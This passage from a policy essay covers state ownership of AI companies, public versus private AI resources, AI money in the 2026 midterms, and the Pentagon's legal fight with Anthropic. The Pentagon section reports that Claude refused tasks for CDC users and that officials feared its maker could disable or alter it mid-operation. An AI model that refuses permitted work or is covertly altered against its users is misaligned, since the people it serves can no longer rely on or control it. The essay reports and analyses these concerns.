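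| Warrant | A right to buy shares later at a fixed price | A further 5% of Intel, under one condition | The company |
| Passive equity | Part of the company's value | 9.9% of Intel | The company |
| Golden share | A special say over certain decisions | US Steel | The company, within limits |
| Operating control | The right to direct a business that others still own | Railways, 1917–20 | The government |
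| Full ownership | The assets and the right to direct them | Nuclear weapons plants after 1946 | The government, often through contractors |

The Intel deal of August 2025 is the usual model for public ownership in AI. By Intel's account, the government bought 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, using money already awarded to Intel under two federal programmes. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy more shares, which it can exercise only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which manufactures chips.

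Intel's description of the government's ownership as passive slightly understates the government's influence. The government has promised to vote with the board, which helps the board in any dispute with other investors. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* quotes Intel's own warning that the stake reduces other stockholders' voting and governance rights. The warrant also discourages Intel from selling the factories that the government most wants to keep in American hands.

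By May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, and President Trump said he should have asked for more (Malay Mail, 2026). By contrast, the government lost about $10 billion when it sold its stake of roughly 60% in General Motors, which it had bought for nearly $50 billion during the 2008 crisis (Fortune, 2025).

No AI developer has yet made such a deal. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to a US sovereign fund. When TIME later asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might." CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that, as of July, Anthropic had held no talks with the administration about a stake, according to a person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg's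 *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in the autumn. At that valuation, 5% would be worth about $70 billion, roughly eight times what the government paid for its share of Intel.

### Whether the owners must be paid

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for much more than 5% public ownership, arguing that a few oligarchs should not own a technology as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction. The best evidence for this comes from the companies' own staff. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, yet Anthropic is still building it. People outside the companies cannot check whether such warnings are honest or meant to advertise the products' power. On this view,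 ownership of AI is a question of sovereignty, and the public's claim should prevail over the companies'.

Ackerman also attacks an Anthropic-drafted bill that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to hurt up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not excuse smaller harms. His better point is that a company proposed the threshold for its own product.

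Some readers took the column for a bailout proposal. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners should get nothing and that the Defense Production Act could provide the means. He acknowledged that he had not known France paid industry large sums for its nationalisations in the 1980s.

The precedents support his view that the state may act, provided it has a statute, but not his view on payment. Britain bought out the East India Company's shareholders, and Congress compensated the railways. In the nuclear case, the government already owned the plants. The Defense Production Act also gives the government less power than he suggests. It once allowed the government to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers passed over that power as too slow in 1952, and Congress let it lapse in 1953. The Act still lets the government give defence orders priority, but not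 take ownership of a company.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders instead argues that Congress should put half the stock of the big AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund, because the data behind AI came from the public. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, objects that the transfer would violate the Takings Clause of the US constitution, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Congress might try to avoid this by drafting the measure as a tax payable in shares, but courts would then have to decide whether it really was a tax. If they required compensation, half of OpenAI alone would cost about $700 billion at the valuation it was seeking.

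A takeover would be much cheaper if the government waited for the companies to fail. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposes nationalization only in that case. It would split each company in two, with research run like a national laboratory and computing run like a water or electricity utility. Waiting for failure fits the historical record better than Ackerman's plan does. The East India Company in 1773, the railways in 1917 and General Motors after 2008 were all in serious trouble when governments stepped in, which left their owners with little bargaining power.

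Schneier and Sanders expect the companies to struggle because the best models are much alike and competitors give away ones that are only months behind. If so, the government would be buying a product it could mostly get for free. They reply that the value is in the scientists and engineers. But they would cut the highest salaries to civil service levels and let anyone who objects leave, so the plan works only if no private rival can still afford to hire the people who leave.

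### Whether officials could run an AI company

Thierer, writing in June 2026, opposes both hard and soft nationalisation. He argues that officials who co-own AI companies would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that these choices would replace the competition that shows what works. Companies would focus on pleasing politicians, he says, and America would lose the openness that made it a leader in computing. He worries most about speech, because a government with influence over a chatbot's owner could influence what the chatbot tells people.

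The telephone case is good evidence for Thierer, because Burleson had a clear legal mandate and still raised prices and reduced competition. Encryption also supports him, since businesses and researchers were right that strong encryption would become an ordinary commercial product. The railways count against him if they did run well under McAdoo, and the bomb counts against him more, because the government directed a very difficult technical project and finished it in about three years. The economist Tyler Cowen answers that the strongest AI models exist because private companies built them, even in China, according to TBPN Digest (2026). That is a reason to doubt that officials could have started the industry, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could keep a laboratory going with the same staff.

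A piece summarised by OODA Loop uses the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning, arguing that it put weapons ahead of electricity that could eventually have cost consumers almost nothing. The criticism of the Commission's priorities is plausible, but the near-zero price is hard to believe because reactors are expensive to build whoever owns them.

Thierer's historical evidence has another weakness. He relies on Alfred Kahn, the economist who helped to abolish the board that set American airline routes and fares after concluding that it protected the airlines. But that board regulated private companies and owned none of them. The example shows that regulators can come to serve an industry, which is a reason to worry about licensing AI models as well as about public ownership of the companies that make them. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, which avoid much of this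 problem. But they would not satisfy anyone who, like Ackerman, thinks the government must be able to stop a particular model.

### Owner, customer and regulator

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, takes a position between the two. He thinks outright seizure, which former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner speculated about, is unlikely in most democracies, but that gradual nationalisation has already begun through government stakes, subsidies and contracts. He would accept small non-voting stakes in companies that benefit from public support if a separate fund holds them, never a ministry that buys or regulates AI. The government would have no power over models' outputs, and the companies would get no exemption from competition law, preference in contracts or automatic rescue.

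The separation is meant to address a conflict of interest. Suppose the government owns 5% of OpenAI, buys its models for federal agencies and decides whether a new model is safe to release. If blocking a release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public's stake would lose $7 billion, and agencies might have to wait for a product they had planned to use. An official might approve the release on good evidence, but rivals and the public would have reason to doubt it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that even small stakes would give the government a financial reason to help these companies grow.

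To some extent the government already has that reason, because it taxes corporate profits. But it taxes every company's profits, including those of new entrants, whereas a stake in a company pays off only if that company does well. Ownership therefore gives the government an additional reason to protect those companies from competitors. Altman's version, in which all the leading companies contribute, would reduce favouritism among them but would still exclude smaller rivals.

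A separate fund would ease day-to-day pressure, since the official testing a model would not be managing the shares. It would do less to limit pressure from a president or Congress that wants the fund to grow, because they have authority over both the fund and the testers. Similarly, Britain relied on the East India Company's annual payment, and when the money stopped, ministers had a financial reason to rescue the company as well as to reform it.

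Thierer's best recent example supports the same conclusion. The government obtained a golden share in US Steel as part of the company's deal with Nippon Steel, and he reports that the Trump administration has used it to stop the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Kalash could fairly answer that his rules would forbid the kind of control a golden share gives. The disagreement is then mostly about whether such rules would last. Kalash gives good reasons for them but no example of a government that kept to them with a company it considered vital to national security. Dolan observes in *Automatic for the people?* that a government could also increase a minority stake over time to gain more control.

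Kalash also explains that a company might welcome such a stake as political insurance, because giving up a little equity could cost it less than harsh regulation or a forced break-up. In that case the public would be getting a share of the profits in exchange for weaker oversight, and might never find out about the trade.

### Karp's claim about liability

Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, warned in March 2026 that AI companies were inviting nationalisation by threatening white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military, according to Futurism. In June he said he had been telling other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", as Fortune (2026) reports. By September he was suggesting, more cynically, that some of them wanted it. He told CNBC that AI companies face potentially unlimited liability, and that the only way to deal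 with it would be to ask the government to nationalise them. NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* gives his remarks at length.

Government control can protect companies from some lawsuits. During federal control of the railways, people had to bring claims against the government's director general, and in 1921 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Missouri Pacific Railroad Co. v. Ault* that the companies were not liable for what happened under government operation. But this protection covered only the period of federal control, so it would not help with older claims, such as the copyright cases that Karp also had in mind, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). Handing over 50% of the business, as Karp discussed, would not help either, because a company stays liable for its own acts whoever owns its stock.

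He is also guessing at motives, as he acknowledges when he remarks that people in business often don't say what they want. Il Foglio points out that neither Altman nor Dario Amodei mentions nationalisation when calling for a larger government role. Altman did say in March that building artificial general intelligence might be better as a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path. Karp himself expects a business to lose most of its value if it hands half of itself to the government, so executives would choose this only if they thought liability would be even worse. Kalash's explanation, political insurance, seems to fit the 5% proposal better, since that proposal would cost the company far less than giving up half. Karp's claim would gain support if a developer asked for immunity from lawsuits as part of a deal over shares.

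### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A government that seized a railway got track, engines and stations, and most of the workers had no other railway to work for. Seizing an AI company is harder, partly because its researchers can resign and join a competitor, possibly abroad. Anthropic also relies partly on Amazon's chips, so a government that took over Anthropic would acquire a contract with Amazon but not the chips themselves, and would need Amazon's cooperation or a second takeover.

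Unlike railways, model weights can be copied, so the government could take a copy and leave the company with the original. The government would probably still have to pay, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property under the Takings Clause. Schneier and Sanders put the useful life of a frontier model at months, so a single seizure would be worth little without the staff to train the next model.

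The railways also served mostly American customers, whereas AI developers sell worldwide and raise money abroad. Funds from the United Arab Emirates have discussed putting up to $10 billion into OpenAI's latest round, and one of them, MGX, has already invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Taking these companies without payment would mean taking property from investors in a friendly state. Foreign customers might also stop using a chatbot owned by the US government, for much the same reasons Thierer gives for American customers.

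The most serious difference is how close the competitors are. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States did, and anyone trying to catch up needed scarce materials and enormous plants. Strong encryption needed only programmers and computers, and controls on it failed within a decade. Frontier AI is between the two. Governments can see and restrict the chips and power that training needs, but published weights spread as easily as encryption software. A government that took over OpenAI would own one of several companies with similar models. Even if it took over every American developer, it could not recall the Chinese models that people have already downloaded.

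## Measuring the resources on each side

A government could try to build frontier models itself instead of taking over an AI company. It would need chips, money and researchers, and private companies currently have far more chips and money than any public AI programme. The size of the gap depends a good deal on which figures one compares.

### Computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers the ownership of AI computing power, using a dataset of about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025. Each machine, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful one in the world. A machine counts as private if a company owned it, public if a government body or university did, and mixed if ownership was shared or if it was a private project that got more than a quarter of its money from a government. The private share of the dataset's total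 performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

Governments kept building supercomputers during those years, but their leading machines became 1.9 times as powerful each year, while the leading company machines became 2.7 times as powerful. In 2019 the top machine was Summit, at a US government laboratory, with hardware worth about $200 million. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with about $7 billion of hardware and over 50 times Summit's performance.

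The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Most of the missing machines probably belong to companies, which disclose less than governments do. The dataset includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. The true private share in 2025 was therefore probably above 80%, and it has probably risen since. At the growth rate Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, world capacity would now be about eight times what it was in March 2025. Public bodies would have had to expand their capacity eightfold as well to keep their 15% share, which seems unlikely given their earlier pace.

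The 80% figure is also based on who owns the machines. A ministry that rents chips from Amazon is using computing power that the dataset counts as private, so the figure is a better guide to who could refuse service than to who uses the machines.

### Money and researchers

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Segal puts the US government's investment in nondefence AI research and development at roughly $3.3 billion for the 2025 fiscal year. At that rate, Anthropic spends about as much in a month as the government invested in that year.

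Much of the gap arises because the two figures are from different dates. If Anthropic's spending grew fourfold a year throughout, it was running at about $6 billion a year in the middle of fiscal 2025, a little under twice the government's figure. The government's figure also leaves out military AI, while Anthropic's presumably includes the cost of serving customers as well as research. The government could afford to compete, since $40 billion is well under 1% of federal spending of around $7 trillion a year, but Congress has not chosen to spend the money this way.

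Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to put $745 billion into AI infrastructure in 2026, according to a Financial Times analysis summarised in The Insider's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft и Meta с 2023 года вложили в ИИ-инфраструктуру*. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an estimate that Europe would need less than that, close to $600 billion over ten years, to become self-sufficient in cloud computing and AI. That would take about 30% of the EU's budget over the period.

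These companies may not be able to keep funding their capital spending from their own earnings. Epoch AI found that capital spending at the five largest American cloud and data-centre companies was growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew by about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. The Financial Times found that the combined free cash flow of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had fallen to $7 billion in a quarter, the lowest in a decade. Alphabet, Google's parent, has raised $85 billion by selling shares. The companies' lead over governments therefore depends increasingly on investors, who could change their minds faster than a government could lose its tax base.

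Companies also disclose their spending selectively. Google, Microsoft and Meta have disclosed a further $900 billion of future commitments for data centres and equipment, but Amazon has published nothing comparable, so a total based on company disclosures will be too low.

Figures on researchers mostly compare countries. Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers and that the United States attracts the most talented, but neither finding separates company staff from government staff. Counts of who builds the models are a rough substitute. According to Pilz and colleagues, American companies had a part in 338 of the 476 notable AI models in Epoch AI's database and trained 18 of the 25 largest. So the people who know how to train a frontier model probably work mostly for companies, although these counts reveal little about how many capable researchers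 governments employ for other purposes.

### How few companies supply the rest

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI buy most of their computing power from others, so they are not the most secure members of the industry. In the last quarter of 2025, Amazon had 32% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 22% and Google 12%, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Гіперскейлери готують 400 млрд дол. інвестицій, Google Cloud попереду всіх*. This market, worth $110.9 billion that quarter, includes ordinary business computing. According to an Oxford University report cited by GZERO Media, nine companies control about 70% of the market for AI computing hubs.

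Chip design is about as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity and that Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, as Mreža reports in *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. Chip companies often don't publish sales numbers, so Epoch AI based its estimates on revenue, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports.

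A government with a modest AI budget can have the most leverage in manufacturing. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026) summarises a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which identifies three companies at chokepoints: Taiwan's TSMC in chip fabrication, South Korea's SK Hynix in memory and the Netherlands' ASML in chipmaking equipment. If the Dutch government refuses an export licence for an ASML machine, the buyer can't get an equivalent elsewhere at any price. But the refusal would also cost one of the country's most important companies a sale, and customers who fear being refused have a reason to fund the development of a rival.

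### What campaign money bought

AI companies and investors tried to use money to influence Congress through the November 2026 midterm elections. They worked mainly through super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. By late September, AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that conceal their donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

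Donors from the AI industry gave to both sides. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, took money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter rules, also gets much of its money from the industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's main organisation in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

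| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85% of their races, and those backed by Public First won 59%. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) nonetheless concludes that the industry's groups did badly and the safety groups did very well. Leading the Future's win rate was high because it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. By Hashim's count, Leading the Future entered just one competitive race, for a Senate seat in South Carolina.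 It spent more than $4.1 million there supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

"Won big" overstates Public First's success, though. It spent nearly a quarter of its money backing Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and outspent Leading the Future almost two to one, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. Its successes included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of AI laws in California and Colorado, who will sit in the House of Representatives.

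*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. This is weak evidence about AI money in particular, because more than $64 million of the $74.7 million these groups spent on losing sides was cryptocurrency money in a single Ohio Senate race.

Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, spent more than $445 million on the elections. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that about $224 million of that supported Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly all the statewide races. Nationally, Democrats gained nine Senate seats and won at least 260 of the 435 House seats, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*. Hashim thinks AI did not decide most people's votes,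 except in some local contests, so the industry may have lost mainly because it backed Republicans in a bad year for them.

It is also unclear what the winners owe their backers. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online advertising campaigns and found contradictory partisan messages. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's MAGA movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Candidates elected with such advertisements have no particular mandate on AI. After Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, he endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

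Still, an industry that mostly wants Congress to do nothing needs fewer allies in Congress than one that wants a new law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats, with 56 seats, would have to win over four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Hashim nevertheless expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 requiring tests and approval for the most powerful models. If no such law passes, it will be hard to tell how far the industry's money was responsible. The Campaign Legal Center also points out that companies keep spending after elections, on lobbying, which lets them press for changes to a bill's wording that few voters will notice.

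Companies can gain leverage without giving politicians anything, because governments come to rely on the tax revenue they generate. Walters (2026), in *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA*, reports that California hopes to close its budget deficit with income tax from people who got rich on AI, including Anthropic employees selling shares. The legislature's budget analyst warned that a collapse of the boom would probably force continuing cuts or tax rises. That gives the state a reason to avoid rules that might hurt the companies. Governor Gavin Newsom has still called for tougher oversight, although he is leaving office and someone else will have to balance the next budget.

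### The votes on data centres

The industry's clearest defeats were local. CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict data centres on ballots in 10 states on the same day (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026), while other trackers counted between 44 and 47. Voters backed restrictions in all but one of the contests (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a mild proposal to require public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

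In Sunbury, Ohio, which has fewer than 9,000 residents, more than 78% of voters supported a ban on data centres that use over 25 megawatts, blocking a $2 billion project that Amazon had planned to start building in 2028, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Amazon planned capital spending of about $200 billion for 2026, so it could easily have afforded the project, but it had no right to build there. In Upper Sandusky, also in Ohio, opponents of a $900 million project needed only 212 valid signatures to put a ban on the ballot. They collected 229, and the ban passed.

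Officials who side with the companies can lose their jobs. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that Piqua's voters recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, after the commission approved a Meta data centre. In Wilmington, where the planning commission had already postponed an Amazon project, about 80% of voters rejected each of four zoning changes that would have allowed data centres.

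These results are less representative than they look. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and people in a town that welcomes a data centre have little reason to petition for a vote. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval requirements. Data Center Resistance, which campaigns against data centres, estimates that the companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was much smaller, the spending achieved very little.

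Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) caution in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that when a town keeps a data centre off its land, the company can usually build it somewhere else. Statewide restrictions would be harder to avoid. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, supports a statewide moratorium, and campaigners want the state's voters to decide on a constitutional limit on data centres in 2027. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Companies could build more abroad, as Google is doing with a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, but they would need land, power and permits from a foreign government.

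## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who sets the terms of military use

National governments often deal with AI companies as customers. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, clashed with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. The government responded by trying to exclude the company from federal work and much private work. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute.

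### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department had vetted the company for 18 months and given it a Top Secret clearance. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human deciding to attack.

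In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so exempting Anthropic would now have meant departing from a general policy.

Dario Amodei gave Anthropic's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The weapons argument concerns the product, which its maker usually knows best, but the surveillance argument is partly a judgement that the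 law is too weak, and Anthropic has no special standing to make that judgement for the country. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Two incidents made officials more suspicious. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders suggested at a meeting in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. Michael took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation while talking to a software vendor. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), on the conservative site RedState, press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation,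 and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

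### The announcements of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to stop. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, a military contractor that supplies Anthropic with computing power, to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order such a boycott.

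Several agencies cut off Claude within hours, before the department had done the paperwork. On 2 March, the next business day, Michael wrote a four-page risk memo, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the formal determination. The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

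Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied in court that it could not. The Pentagon runs its own fixed copy of the model, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Each update is a whole new model, which the Pentagon tests before installing. The government offered no evidence against this and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Michael's office could have learned how the system worked by asking Anthropic before the designation.

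### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. Judge Lin's order describes an internal memo, later published by The Information, in which Amodei told his staff about a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on. He called it "safety theater" and accused both of lying about the dispute.

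Amodei's memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to, because he was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer. Hegseth's January order is better evidence, because it required every AI contract to allow any lawful use. OpenAI probably accepted that clause and offered its safeguards alongside it.

The value of those safeguards depends on whether they can stop a lawful request. If they can, OpenAI has kept some of the control that the Pentagon would not accept from Anthropic, and the two companies differ mainly in how far officials trust them. If they cannot, OpenAI's military customers can do what Anthropic refused to allow, as long as government lawyers consider it legal. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

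### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in Judge Lin's trial court in California.

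| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Supply Chain Security Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
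| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (25 September 2026) |

On 26 March Lin blocked the two announcements and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, without deciding whether it was legal. The United States was by then at war with Iran, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges gave more weight to wartime military procurement than to a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company.

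In her August judgment, Lin held that section 3252 covers covert attacks by hostile parties, and that a company openly insisting on a contract term is not an adversary. She also found that officials had skipped legal safeguards. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he only asserted that none were available. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead.

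A month later Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the Supply Chain Security Act is worded differently and does not require a bad motive. Both courts could therefore be right about what the two statutes mean.

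The two rulings are harder to reconcile on fair procedure. Lin ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the designation took effect. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's own decision of 18 August, which required the government to give the technology company Hesai that chance before labelling it a "Chinese military company". In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that a chance to respond afterwards was enough, because the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges pointed to the Iran war, which began within days of the dispute. But the Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove Claude, which makes it harder to see why it could not wait a week or two to hear from Anthropic first.

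### Whether training a model counts as manipulating it

The majority's main argument is that the Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that someone will manipulate how a product works so that it fails to do what the government needs. Anthropic openly says that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and in the majority's view this training deliberately controls how the product works. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, regardless of its motives.

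MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas also noted that Claude had already refused tasks for government users, and that a critical defence system might therefore "fail to engage". The refusals that government lawyers emphasised in California happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode shows that trained-in limits can hinder government users, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for national security work.

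The two courts described Anthropic's technical control differently. Lin found that the two military restrictions were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce contractual restrictions through training. These descriptions can both be accurate if Lin's applies to the copy of Claude already on Pentagon systems and Katsas's to the next model Anthropic trains. The Pentagon would test that model before using it, but no test can cover every situation in a war. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

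But every developer's model is a black box in this sense, and government lawyers conceded before Lin that Anthropic's was no riskier than the rest. Anthropic differed only in having told the Pentagon which lawful uses it objected to. A supplier that kept the same objections to itself would be at least as dangerous and much harder to identify.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant hostile or deceptive acts. The list also includes "extract data", which describes an act without specifying a motive. This slightly supports the majority, though few people extract data from military systems innocently. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point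 to a different kind of threat.

Henderson's practical objection is stronger. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. A law firm's analysis in the National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay, and so could also deny the government a service. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks about a logistics company that will not send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

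The Pentagon could answer that the Act has other limits. The secretary must find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would do. But the D.C. Circuit let Hegseth make a "clean break" without checking, system by system, where Claude's restrictions mattered. If courts defer that far, the limits depend mostly on the secretary's own restraint.

### Punishment for speech or a failed negotiation

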